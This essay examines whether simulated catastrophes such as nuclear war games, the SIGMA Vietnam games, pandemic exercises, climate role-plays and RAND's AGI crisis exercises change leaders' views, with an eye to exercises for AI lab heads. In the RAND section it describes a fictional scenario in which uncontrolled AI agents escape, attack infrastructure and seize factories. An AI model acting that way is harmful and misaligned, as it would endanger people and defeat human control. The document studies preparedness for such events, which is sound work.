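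The order of events therefore doesn't prove either reading. Reagan made so many decisions about nuclear weapons that both a hawkish one and a cautious one would have followed an exercise held in any month of his presidency. To credit the exercise, a historian would need a document from the time in which someone cites it as a reason, or a comparison with a similar leader who didn't take part. Reagan's directives approved preparations for fighting a nuclear war within three months of the exercise. This counts against the strongest version of the conversion account, in which he left the Situation Room unwilling to approve them.

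### What Reagan wrote about *The Day After*

Reagan's reaction to *The Day After*, ABC's 1983 film about a nuclear attack on Lawrence, Kansas, is better documented than any leader's reaction to an exercise because he wrote it down the same day. He watched a tape at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983, he called the film very effective and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed".

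That half of the popular story is true. He then wrote that his own reaction was that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". He saw the two aims as going together, and deterrence was already his policy.

In his *Diary Entry* for 18 November, two days before the broadcast, Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and described a plan to "take it over". George Shultz, the Secretary of State, would appear on ABC straight afterwards to argue that the film showed why the administration should carry on as it was. So the White House also drew a reputational lesson about how to handle the audience.

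The same entry contains the most cautious thought of the three. Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them, without being soft, that nobody intended to attack them. He also described a "most sobering" briefing that day from Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey on the complete plan for a nuclear attack. Weinberger and Vessey had secretly made the decisions in Proud Prophet that summer. The briefing was an obvious occasion to tell him about the game, if they ever did, but he mentioned only the plan, which the Chiefs had spent two years preparing at his request.

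In the week after the broadcast, the first American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range weapons. In January 1984 Reagan gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. The film, the briefing, the growing evidence of Soviet fear and possibly Proud Prophet had all come in the preceding seven months, and the diary does not show how much each influenced the speech.

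### Whether the Soviet Union bought fewer weapons after 1972

General Danilevich said that Brezhnev's hand trembled during the 1972 exercise. One possible test of whether the exercise made Soviet leaders more careful is whether they bought fewer weapons afterward.

Growth in Soviet defence spending slowed after the exercise, but not straight away. The CIA's *Soviet Defense Spending 1973-82* (1984) estimated that spending grew by about 6% a year from 1973 to 1976, and by less than 2% a year from then until 1982. Weapons purchases, which had driven the earlier growth, hardly grew after 1976. Spending on intercontinental missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers fell by about 6% a year.

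American agencies later moved the start of the slowdown from 1976 to 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. The earlier date is closer to the exercise, which slightly strengthens the case that the exercise encouraged restraint, although factories in 1974 were probably still filling orders from older plans.

CIA analysts offered other explanations in *Rubles* (1985), a set of papers for the White House. They were not sure why growth had slowed, but suggested trouble in developing new weapons, economic problems such as transport bottlenecks, and a decision to modernise industry first. They also warned that procurement had levelled off at a very high level. Between 1976 and 1983 the Soviet Union bought 1,100 intercontinental missiles and more than 700 submarine-launched ones. Brezhnev's fear might still have been one cause among several, since the CIA could count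 missiles far more easily than it could learn motives. But Danilevich himself said that Brezhnev left the choice of forces to his defence minister, which weakens the link between Brezhnev's fear and the budget.

Brezhnev also signed the first strategic arms agreement with Richard Nixon in May 1972, but the negotiations had opened in 1969, before the exercise. That timing weakens the agreement as evidence that the exercise made him more cautious, although it is the most tempting evidence for that view.

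There is a clearer record of what a senior player concluded from a Polish exercise the following year, KRAJ-73. *Cognitive Hyper-Dissonance*, a study of nuclear exercises on both sides by Blackwell (2020) of the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes a 24-hour simulation of nuclear war between the Warsaw Pact and NATO in which 107 nuclear strikes hit Polish territory. In the critique after this simulated ruin of his country, the Polish defence minister, Wojciech Jaruzelski, named NATO's arsenal as the danger. He called for vigilance against its new weapons and pointed to the growth in Pershing I missiles in West Germany from 28 to 180 in three years.

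### The Vietnam games of 1964

The SIGMA games are a harder test because they had senior players, predicted the disaster that followed, and are well documented. The Joint Chiefs' gaming agency ran them from 1962 to 1967 to explore whether the United States could win in Vietnam. Two took place in 1964, while Lyndon Johnson's advisers were planning to bomb North Vietnam.

In the first game, in April, lieutenant colonels to brigadier generals and civilians of similar rank formed three teams of about 15, according to the catalogue entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I 64 Final Report*. Harold Ford, who attended as a CIA analyst, recalled in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that by the end American air strikes had done heavy damage, but North Vietnam was still increasing its military pressure in the South. The American team could expand the war and risk bringing in China, or de-escalate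 and lose credibility. At the critique on the last day, General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, furiously accused somebody of rigging the game.

Two CIA participants told their director, John McCone, in a memo that the players had made "facile assumptions" about what bombing would achieve and had badly underestimated American public opinion. Ford knew of no reaction to the memo.

Principals and their close colleagues played the September game. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, took part, and General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, led the team playing North Vietnam. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, reported the account of Robert Johnson, a former State Department official who had run a parallel study of the bombing. Wheeler's team responded to the American bombing by sending more troops south. When the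 game ended, the Americans were still bombing and South Vietnam was worse off than before.

Early in 1965 the administration began reprisal raids, which grew into the sustained bombing campaign that the Pentagon Papers' *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins* describes. Ford noted that the real use of air power somewhat resembled what the American team did in the April game, and that the results were also somewhat similar.

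Some players did change their minds, or at least became surer of their doubts. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found that McCone and George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, recorded losing confidence in bombing and escalation. Ball asked his chief, Dean Rusk, why they were considering air attacks after a game had shown them to be ineffective. But LeMay, Bundy and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, dismissed the games. LeMay's side thought the games gave air power too little weight, and McNamara thought they emphasized human emotions at the expense of rational calculation of damage.

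The games seem to have influenced both Ball and McCone, but only Ball argued against bombing, and he was already a likely sceptic. He had served on the survey that studied the limited effects of Allied bombing on Germany, and Robert Johnson's study had also reached him. McCone moved away from restraint. According to Ford, he held through late 1964 and early 1965 that if the United States bombed at all, it should do so suddenly and on a large scale.

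The findings may not have reached the president. Schneider and Ganz could not trace them beyond McNamara, but Robert Johnson thought Lyndon Johnson had probably read them. H. R. McMaster, a retired general who wrote a history of these decisions, said at a Hoover Institution event that the administration ignored the games' ominous conclusions.

Robert Johnson's explanation was that policymakers "felt that they had no alternative". His committee could not offer one, because everybody expected a negotiated settlement to lead to a Communist takeover. If that is right, the games failed to change policy partly because they showed that one option was bad without making any other more acceptable. Someone designing an exercise for a chief executive faces the same difficulty if the only alternative to running a dangerous model is losing the market to a rival.

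### Smallpox and pandemic flu

Public health exercises are useful comparisons because nobody has to arm against a virus, although governments can still prepare for the wrong one.

Dark Winter was a tabletop exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and three partner organisations ran it at Andrews Air Force Base in June 2001. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, former senior officials played most of the National Security Council, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. The players had 12 million doses of vaccine and ran short in the second week of the outbreak. By the end of the exercise, 16,000 people in 25 states had smallpox and 1,000 had died. The organisers' worst forecast was a million deaths. They had assumed that each patient would infect ten others, a rate that several epidemiologists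 considered too high.

Later policy was in line with the lessons of the exercise. In November 2001 the government ordered another 155 million doses, which, with existing supplies and orders, would be enough to cover the population. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced compulsory vaccination for about half a million military personnel and voluntary vaccination for a similar number of health workers. The voluntary program fell far short, with only about 40,000 civilians vaccinated, because hospitals worried about side effects and compensation and no outbreak came.

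Dark Winter probably contributed to this. Journalists later reported that Vice President Dick Cheney watched a video of it within days of the 11 September attacks, and he became a strong supporter of vaccination. But the anthrax letters that killed five people that autumn, and the administration's belief that Iraq might have smallpox, would have been powerful reasons even without the exercise. The government had also ordered 40 million doses in 2000, before Dark Winter. And if Cheney's reaction mattered, he was reacting to a recording, which supports the use of films and briefings but does little to show that principals must play.

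Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's health secretary, took part in Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016. About 950 people from ministries, the health service, local government and prisons worked through the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Ministers held simulated emergency meetings. Hunt later told the UK's Covid-19 inquiry that officials asked him to approve emptying intensive care beds to save more lives elsewhere, and that he refused.

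The organisers' report, which the government kept from the public until 2020, concluded that Britain could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. Ministers agreed to act, and officials set up a board to improve readiness and drafted emergency legislation, parts of which became part of the Coronavirus Act of 2020. Then the government moved the staff to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. When Covid-19 arrived, officials had completed only eight of the report's 22 recommendations.

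After Cygnus, Britain had an active minister, a list of tasks and a record made at the time of what had gone wrong, but most of the work still went undone. That could happen without any leader rejecting the lesson. The inquiry also criticised Britain for preparing too narrowly for influenza, and for planning more to cope with deaths than to stop the spread. Completing every recommendation would have helped, particularly in social care, but the plan would still have been designed for influenza rather than Covid-19.

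### Why a frightened leader may arm

Reagan's diary, Jaruzelski's critique and the disagreement over SIGMA have a common explanation. A simulated catastrophe can convince leaders that the outcome would be terrible, but their response depends on where they think the danger comes from.

A simple calculation makes the point. Let D be the damage from a war, c the cost of arming, and p the chance of war, with one value if the leader arms and another if the leader holds back. Arming is the better choice when

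(p if holding back − p if arming) × D > c.

An exercise that only makes the horror more vivid raises D. A larger D strengthens the case for arming if the leader thinks weakness invites attack (the bracket is positive), and the case for restraint if the leader thinks more weapons or faster launch procedures make war more likely (the bracket is negative).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that arming costs 1 unit and a leader believes it cuts the chance of war by one percentage point. Arming is then worth it only if a war would do more than 100 units of damage. If fear from the exercise raises the leader's estimate of that damage from 50 units to 200, the leader now has a reason to arm.

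An exercise can change what players think causes a catastrophe only if it shows them how one starts. Soviet organisers generally fixed the cause in the script. Blackwell found that their scenarios began with a NATO attack, after which Warsaw Pact forces usually tried to strike first with nuclear weapons. These exercises gave a commander who rehearsed them for twenty years no reason to ask whether his own side might cause the war. In Proud Prophet, players could watch a limited strike grow into a general one while neither side believed the other's explanations, which gave them some reason to fear the procedure as well as the enemy. In an AI exercise, one chief executive may blame the rival's model and another the missing shutdown procedure, and they could leave with opposite plans.

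Supporters of deterrence have a serious case against treating the first conclusion as a failure. Weinberger argued that the United States needed forces that could survive Soviet strikes over a long period, so that no Soviet planner could expect to gain from a first strike. The officials who designed this policy thought that a president who could only surrender or launch everything might not be believed, and that a credible middle course would make war less likely. A government whose forces can survive an attack also has less reason to launch in a hurry on a doubtful warning. Weinberger insisted that nuclear war would have no winners, but he also said publicly that any defence secretary who was "planning not to prevail" deserved impeachment.

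Events fit this case fairly well. The Soviet Union did not attack, and the INF Treaty abolished the same class of missiles whose arrival had ended the talks in 1983. But Gorbachev's coming to power could also explain these events, and we can't know what would have happened without the build-up.

The sharpest objection came from General David Jones, who had approved the basic concepts of Ivy League 82 as chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Later in 1982 he told reporters that he saw little chance of keeping a nuclear war limited or protracted, and he called preparing for one a potential "bottomless pit". Weinberger signed the guidance for a protracted war in the same month as Ivy League, so the civilian and military heads of the department that ran the exercise disagreed. Neither man is on record citing the exercise as his reason.

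### How a few conversions can fill the record

Even a set of accurate stories can mislead, because people are far more likely to tell stories about leaders who were transformed by an exercise than about leaders who went back to work unchanged.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 leaders go through a simulated catastrophe and it changes the views of five. If 80% of those five become the subject of a published story, but only 2% of the other 95 do, we would expect 4 stories about leaders who changed and 1.9 about those who did not. About 68% of the stories would be about leaders who changed. A reader who collected every published story would therefore conclude that simulated catastrophes change the views of about two leaders in three, when the true rate was one in twenty.

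The result depends on how much more likely a changed leader's story is to be told than an unchanged leader's, here 40 to 1. If both were equally likely to be told, the stories would show the true 5%. With the same 40 to 1 ratio and only one leader in 100 changed, 29% of the stories would still show conversion. This would happen even if everyone were honest and remembered accurately, and late recollection would add its own errors.

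A similar selection effect applies to the exercises in this section. Historians write about SIGMA because the United States lost in Vietnam, and people in Britain argued about Cygnus because a pandemic followed. Games that predicted disasters that never happened attract fewer articles, so well-known exercises seem better at predicting events than exercises in general.

The remedy is to start from a list of everyone exposed to an exercise. Schneider and Ganz provide a small start for SIGMA, naming two senior figures whose confidence fell and three who dismissed the findings. The list for nuclear exercises would be long. Blackwell counted 208 land-based exercises by the United States and the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1990, excluding White House games and seminar-room war games like Proud Prophet. Political leaders were probably absent from most of them, and nobody appears to have worked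 out how many they attended or what those leaders went on to do.

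## Experiments on whether exercises change the people who play

Questioning every participant before and after an exercise avoids the bias towards dramatic stories and the reliance on memories recorded long afterwards. Most studies that come close to this are about climate simulations, and most of the players were students, though some recent work covers officials and executives.

"Change" can mean several things. Frank Jones, writing in War Room, calls the theory of how games affect policy learning contested and borrows a definition of learning from the political scientist Jack Levy. By that definition, people learn from experience when their beliefs change, when they become more or less confident in beliefs they already held, or when they acquire new skills or procedures. The climate researchers mostly measured beliefs and intentions, and the cybersecurity researchers mostly measured skills.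 Hardly anyone measured confidence, although an exercise could do harm by raising it.

### The World Climate studies

In World Climate, players represent six countries or blocs at a United Nations negotiation and try to agree on cuts that would keep global warming well below 2°C. A facilitator briefs them, each delegation announces its pledges, and a computer model called C-ROADS calculates the resulting warming. The organisers say the first round always falls short. The players ask why, the facilitator shows them what the warming would do to coastal cities and food production, and they negotiate again before a closing discussion. This is close to a tabletop exercise, except that a published model, rather than the facilitator, works out the consequences.

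Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, studied 39 sessions in eight countries with 2,042 participants, aged from 11 to over 75. Sessions lasted between an hour and a half and three hours. Participants filled in one survey before the session and another after it, each within a few minutes to several days of the session. The researchers put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the answers to related questions.

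| What the survey measured | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that humans cause climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Knowing its likely impacts | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Understanding how carbon dioxide builds up | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Feeling of urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The effect size is the change divided by the spread of people's answers. For urgency, that is 0.05 divided by 0.13, or 0.38, which means the average participant finished roughly where someone at the 65th percentile had started. The researchers count 0.3 as small and 0.5 as medium.

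Only 42% of participants returned a usable pair of surveys. If the other 58% had not changed at all, the average gain in urgency would have been about 0.02 instead of 0.05. There was also no comparison group. People who have just spent two hours with an enthusiastic facilitator know which answers the facilitator would like. A good lecture might also have changed their views as much. Self-selection is less of a worry, because the 44% of participants who had to attend as part of an unrelated course gained about as much as the volunteers.

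After the game, 81% of respondents said it had increased their motivation to address climate change, and about half of that group said it had increased a lot. But the average intention to act, measured before and after, rose by only 0.04. The comparison is rough because motivation and intention are not quite the same thing, but it suggests that people who are asked whether an exercise changed them report more change than their before-and-after answers show. Accounts of players being converted by an exercise depend entirely on this kind of self-report.

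Nearly all the gain came from people who started out least concerned. In the lowest third, urgency rose from 0.59 to 0.69, while in the highest third it fell from 0.88 to 0.87. The researchers explain this as a ceiling effect, since people near the top of the scale have little room to rise. Part of the difference is probably regression to the mean, because some people in the lowest third had given unusually low answers that day and would have scored higher the next time without playing. Lab heads who have already signed a statement about slowing AI development would probably start near the top, so a survey like this one might show no change in them whatever effect the exercise had.

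The results are more encouraging about people with a political reason to resist. The 40% of American participants who opposed government regulation of markets felt less urgency before the game than those who favoured it, and the game cut the difference from 0.06 to 0.03.

Participants who came to feel more urgency or more hope also tended to report a stronger intention to act, whereas those who learned more facts did not. This is the main evidence that simulations work by making people feel something. But participants reported their feelings and intentions on the same questionnaire within a few minutes, so a general mood of agreement could have raised both.

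The survey also could not easily detect a hawkish lesson. Its questions about intentions covered reducing one's own emissions, talking to friends and family, and taking political action in support of climate policy. A player who concluded that other countries would cheat, and that their own country should therefore hold back, could have shown this only by giving low scores.

### The simulator without the role-play

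A randomised experiment with a related simulator, En-ROADS, comes closer to comparing exercises with briefings. En-ROADS is a free online climate model that lets users try out policies such as carbon prices and see the resulting temperature. Researchers divided 249 students at a German distance-learning university into four groups. Three groups spent eight minutes using the simulator, with different amounts of guidance, to find policies that would limit warming to 1.5°C. The fourth spent eight minutes looking at two screenshots, one of which showed a solution.

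Afterwards the groups did not differ significantly in sense of urgency, emotional concern or motivation to act, but people who had used the simulator felt better able to judge climate policies with its help. The experiment was too small to reliably detect differences that were less than medium-sized, so it might have missed gains as small as those in World Climate. Using a simulator alone for eight minutes is also a limited form of exercise, and the experiment did not test what negotiating with other people would have added.

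The students who used the simulator also learned some lessons its makers would not have chosen. Compared with the screenshot group, they rated energy efficiency as less effective and a breakthrough in zero-carbon energy as more effective. Facilitators who run En-ROADS sessions for leaders report the opposite on both points. The guidance given with a simulation, and perhaps the guide's own views, may therefore matter as much as the simulation.

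### Officials and executives

The closest research to the case of lab heads comes from facilitated sessions of the climate simulator En-ROADS with people in positions of authority. MIT Sloan's announcement, *Interactive simulation motivates climate action at the top* (2026), describes 37 sessions with 949 decision-makers, including members of Congress, mayors and senior company executives. About 32%, or roughly 300 people, answered surveys before and after their session. Their understanding of which policies work improved, and they became more motivated to act. Online sessions did about as well as sessions in person. The announcement doesn't give the size of these changes or mention a comparison group.

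An earlier abstract from the same programme, Noiseux and Coleman's *Can simulated climate action motivate real-world decision-making?*, covers more than 1,500 leaders and reports that every leader interviewed intended to act. Their plans ranged from showing the model to colleagues to setting up a $100 million clean technology fund. This may be because the sessions were very persuasive, or because only leaders who had enjoyed them agreed to be interviewed.

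The evidence that the effect lasts comes from a role-playing version. Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action*, followed 1,246 participants and found that gains in knowledge and engagement persisted for six months and led to action. Few other studies of exercises follow people for that long. However, Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025) explains that participants attributed these actions to the simulation, and some of them may have acted anyway. Climate Interactive also helped build En-ROADS, and its executive director was one of the researchers. The findings are still worth taking seriously, but a study by somebody else would help test them.

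*The Effect of Interactive Climate Policy Simulation with En-ROADS* examined policymakers' public behavior instead of asking them about it, comparing about 1.7 million tweets from 140 policymakers who had used the simulator and 447 who had not. Those who had used it later tweeted more about the urgency of climate change and about the most effective policies. The increase in tweets about urgency remained after the researchers controlled for differences between individuals and between months. However, the people who chose to take part already tweeted more about the climate, and an earlier analysis with only 140 policymakers in the comparison group had found no significant effect on how often participants raised the subject.

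Tweets may also be a poor measure of whether an exercise changes what its players do. Wynes, Dickau and colleagues (2023), in *Frequent pro-climate messaging does not predict pro-climate voting by United States legislators*, studied members of Congress in the six months before the 2020 election and found no link between how often they tweeted about climate change and how they voted on it. Similarly, a chief executive may speak more gravely about AI after an exercise without acting differently.

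### Cybersecurity exercises

Cybersecurity exercises look more like the proposed AI exercises, since the players handle an unfolding technical incident under time pressure. But researchers usually study whether the players performed well or found the session useful, and seldom whether they changed their minds. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, report on 25 exercises with 743 trainees, mostly undergraduates. They saw more engagement and collaboration, based on feedback forms and discussions among eight instructors, but had no comparison group. They also mention six ransomware exercises that another team ran for 90 decision-makers, who found them valuable but too short.

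Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, analyzed records of what players did rather than their opinions. A software platform logged everything that 23 teams, with 76 learners in total, did in exercises of about 90 minutes, including their emails to fictional colleagues. Using the logs and the text of the emails, a statistical model could predict fairly well whether a team would complete a given task, ranking a completed task above a failed one about 80% of the time.

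That is useful for an organiser who wants to rehearse, because it shows that software can record performance in detail without asking players how they feel. It doesn't show that the exercise improved performance, which would require testing the same people later or comparing them with people who had not played.

### Who plays, and whether it matters

Political scientists use wargames mainly to find out what people would do in a crisis. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider argue in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022) that games let scholars study rare events, or topics on which evidence is hard to observe. The player's identity matters a great deal for this purpose, because students' choices in a game may reveal little about what presidents would do.

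The oldest example comes from RAND in the early 1950s, where mathematicians and social scientists built rival simulations of the Cold War. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) attributes the difference to the social scientists' game, which was much more realistic and engaged the players' emotions, and argues that the experience had lasting effects on the people involved. This is the best historical support for the idea that realism makes players more restrained. But the games also had different players, and social scientists might have been slower to launch in any game. To separate the two explanations, each group would have had to play the other's game.

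*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses declassified records to study games with senior American officials. The players generally decided against using nuclear weapons, partly because they feared retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. Real leaders have also refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945, as Ludvik (2019) points out in *Article Review 120*, so the games are at least consistent with history. But senior players do not always hold back, as Weinberger's choices in Proud Prophet show.

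Restraint during a game does not show that the game changed anyone, because an official may have arrived already unwilling to use nuclear weapons. Pauly's evidence is about the attitudes that senior people brought with them. The much larger study by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer has the same limit. It used a game with 580 players to test how cyber weapons affect nuclear stability, and found that fear of cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. With hundreds of players, one dramatic session cannot dominate the result, as it can in the history of Proud Prophet, but the study measured choices inside the game, not whether playing changed the players.

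Students and leaders may well hold different views before an exercise begins. The Belfer Center's notice for a talk by Pauly, *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, mentions research casting doubt on whether the American public has any norm against nuclear use, and adds that the public doesn't make the decision. But for an exercise meant to change minds, it matters more whether leaders' views change in the same way as other people's. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist, pooled experiments run on both political elites and the public and found that the two groups usually responded much alike. That gives some reason to take the World Climate results seriously even though few of the players held any power.

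These experiments are limited evidence about AI company heads. Their elite respondents are mostly legislators and officials answering questions, whereas a chief executive also has to deal with a board, investors and competitors. The En-ROADS sessions did include company executives, but participants were rarely asked to give up their firm's main product. Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of any exercise on the heads of frontier labs, and there are too few of them for a large one.

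### How an exercise might change a mind

The usual explanation for why exercises change players is that the experience is vivid, and the World Climate data on urgency are consistent with this. One undergraduate was surprised at how angry the negotiation made them. Interactive models can also raise concern without role-play. The review *Narrative visualizations* describes an experiment in which simulations of different emissions scenarios made people more worried about climate change, but warns that users may disengage if they get too little or too much guidance.

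Taking another person's role is supposed to help because it shows players how their own actions look from the other side. None of the World Climate studies isolates this effect, and considering another side's view can backfire. In experiments published in 2006, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman asked people in competitive situations to consider the other side's point of view. The participants behaved more selfishly, apparently because they now expected the others to be selfish. A lab head who plays a rival might come to understand the rival's fears, or become convinced that the rival will never stop.

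Other people in the room probably matter too. About a quarter of the leaders interviewed in the En-ROADS research said that social interaction had influenced what they learned and how they planned to act. UMass Lowell's *How participatory simulation motivates climate action* describes students who credited World Climate with making them more aware of the risks and more confident that people could deal with them together. The researchers chose students whose sense of urgency had risen most, so these accounts may help explain how the game works when it works, but not how often it does.

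Players decide what the exercise meant during the closing discussion, which gives the facilitator a great deal of influence. Vykopal and colleagues found that a discussion exercise loses its value without a facilitator to bring out disagreement or slow down a group that agrees too quickly. A facilitator can also hurry the group towards agreement. Organisers could test the discussion's effect fairly simply by running the same scenario with and without it, but none of these studies did so.

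### Why surviving a disaster can breed confidence

Players who cut off a simulated rogue model with minutes to spare may go home feeling that they can handle such a crisis. Research on near misses, which are events that avoided disaster only by luck, suggests that this feeling is dangerous.

In 2008 Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published experiments in which students and NASA staff rated a fictional project manager about as favourably when the mission had narrowly escaped failure as when it had simply succeeded. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not, because the situation felt safer to them. In 2012, with Matthew Cronin, they found that people took fewer precautions if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

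Some extra confidence after a real near miss is reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader thinks incidents of a certain kind end in disaster either 10% or 50% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. The leader's overall estimate of the risk is then 30%. Surviving one such incident makes the lower figure more likely, so the estimate should fall to about 24%. This reasoning fails in an exercise if the organiser decided beforehand that the players would survive, because the outcome then reflects only the organiser's intentions. An organiser who scripts a narrow escape to keep up morale could therefore mislead players into lowering their estimate of the risk.

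The most relevant study of chief executives, published by Gennaro Bernile, Vineet Bhagwat and Raghavendra Rau in 2017, compared American chief executives according to the natural disasters that had struck the places where they grew up. Those who had lived through disasters without extreme consequences ran their companies more aggressively, with more debt and more acquisitions, than those who had seen no fatal disasters. Those who had seen the most destructive disasters were more cautious. The study is useful because it covers company heads making decisions that cost money, but it compares people with different childhoods, and living through a disaster as a child is very different from attending a two-hour meeting. If anything carries over, an exercise seems more likely to resemble the milder disasters, because every player knows that nobody will be hurt.

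## AI crisis exercises with government officials

Officials have already played in many simulated AI crises, and the best-documented ones come from RAND. Rich Girven, who works on RAND's programme, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025. These totalled more than 1,400 hours of play, or about 13 players per run at two hours a run. RAND's page *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

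Girven wrote that the goal "is not prediction but preparedness", so it would be unfair to call these exercises failures for not showing that they changed anyone's mind. They do show what officials and policy analysts chose in a particular fictional crisis. Except in the role-playing games described later, the players discussed here came mostly from government and policy research. RAND also has a scenario for business and civil society, and the US Army has run an exercise with company executives.

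### Robot Insurgency, turn by turn

RAND's loss-of-control scenario is Robot Insurgency. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October. Each player takes a job on the Principals Committee and argues for that department's interests, without having to imitate anyone who has held the job. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume politics and technology are much as they are today unless the briefing says otherwise.

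An expert then tells the players that attacks have hit computer-controlled machinery across the United States, including driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, so to some extent they are choosing among options that RAND wrote.

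The participants' first choices depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to act before China could move elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI system had acted on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They saw that they could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so they looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included isolating suspect data centres, hardening military communications and planning how to disable dangerous robots. All four groups also wanted to shut down exposed machinery, but doubted that the government could. The possibility of further attacks made them more inclined to take aggressive measures.

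In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through systems around the world and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted. All four groups now wanted to counterattack, with ideas ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four also said that cooperation with China was vital and that a back channel should already exist. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck systems the country needed.

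The back channel and better means of shutting systems down were cautious lessons, but others were hawkish. In every run, some players argued that the answer to AI-enabled attacks was AI-enabled defence, and wanted a plan to keep developing it while under attack. None of the capabilities and plans that Smith and colleagues list would slow the development of the kind of AI that caused the disaster. That may reflect the exercise's design more than the players' views, since the story begins after the agents have escaped and the organisers were looking for what the government would need in order to respond.

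The players were also less senior than the setting suggests. Of the 50, 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations, and 17 were current or former government officials, including the seven principals. The highest former rank that Smith and colleagues mention is deputy secretary. Only one run consisted entirely of officials, and another had one official and eleven analysts. Smith and colleagues report how many runs a point came up in, but not which ones, so readers can't tell whether the officials chose differently from the analysts. The organisers also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs.

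### When the news is about a rival

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND scenario about a race to AGI. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

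The players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified ways to give the labs access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind than about the danger to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

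The premise probably steered the players towards competition. Both pieces of news are about who will get there first, and the company is asking for help. No AI system has gone wrong, so a player who worries about safety has to raise the subject unprompted, while a player who worries about China can point to the briefing. Recommending a slowdown looks like choosing to lose. The premise did not dictate the players' answer, though, since some of them recommended an understanding with China.

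Robot Insurgency gives clearer evidence that players' responses depend on the premise. In one two-hour meeting, the same people considered mobilising against China under one explanation of the attack and thought cooperation essential under another. Comparing Robot Insurgency with Two Moonshots is less reliable because RAND selected players for their experience and did not assign them to scenarios at random.

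The race premise has a good defence, since an American government might really have to deal with a Chinese crash programme, and officials who have argued about one beforehand may be less likely to panic. But an organiser could build support for a policy just by choosing the scenario, without manipulating the discussion. Two Moonshots could produce support for spending on AI, and Robot Insurgency could produce support for a hotline to Beijing. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to emphasise loss of control because people often describe the potential harm as very large.

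Players do not necessarily want to restrict AI even when it is central to the disaster. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 participants in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The capability they ranked highest was better biological surveillance and early warning, which is sensible preparation for any pandemic but would not change AI development.

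### European cabinets and a national champion

The 2026 exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France had more consistently senior players. In each country, Shamir and colleagues had fifteen to twenty senior officials play Cabinet members, using RAND's two-turn format. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The scenario was about misuse, so the exercises provide little evidence of how officials would handle a system that nobody could control.

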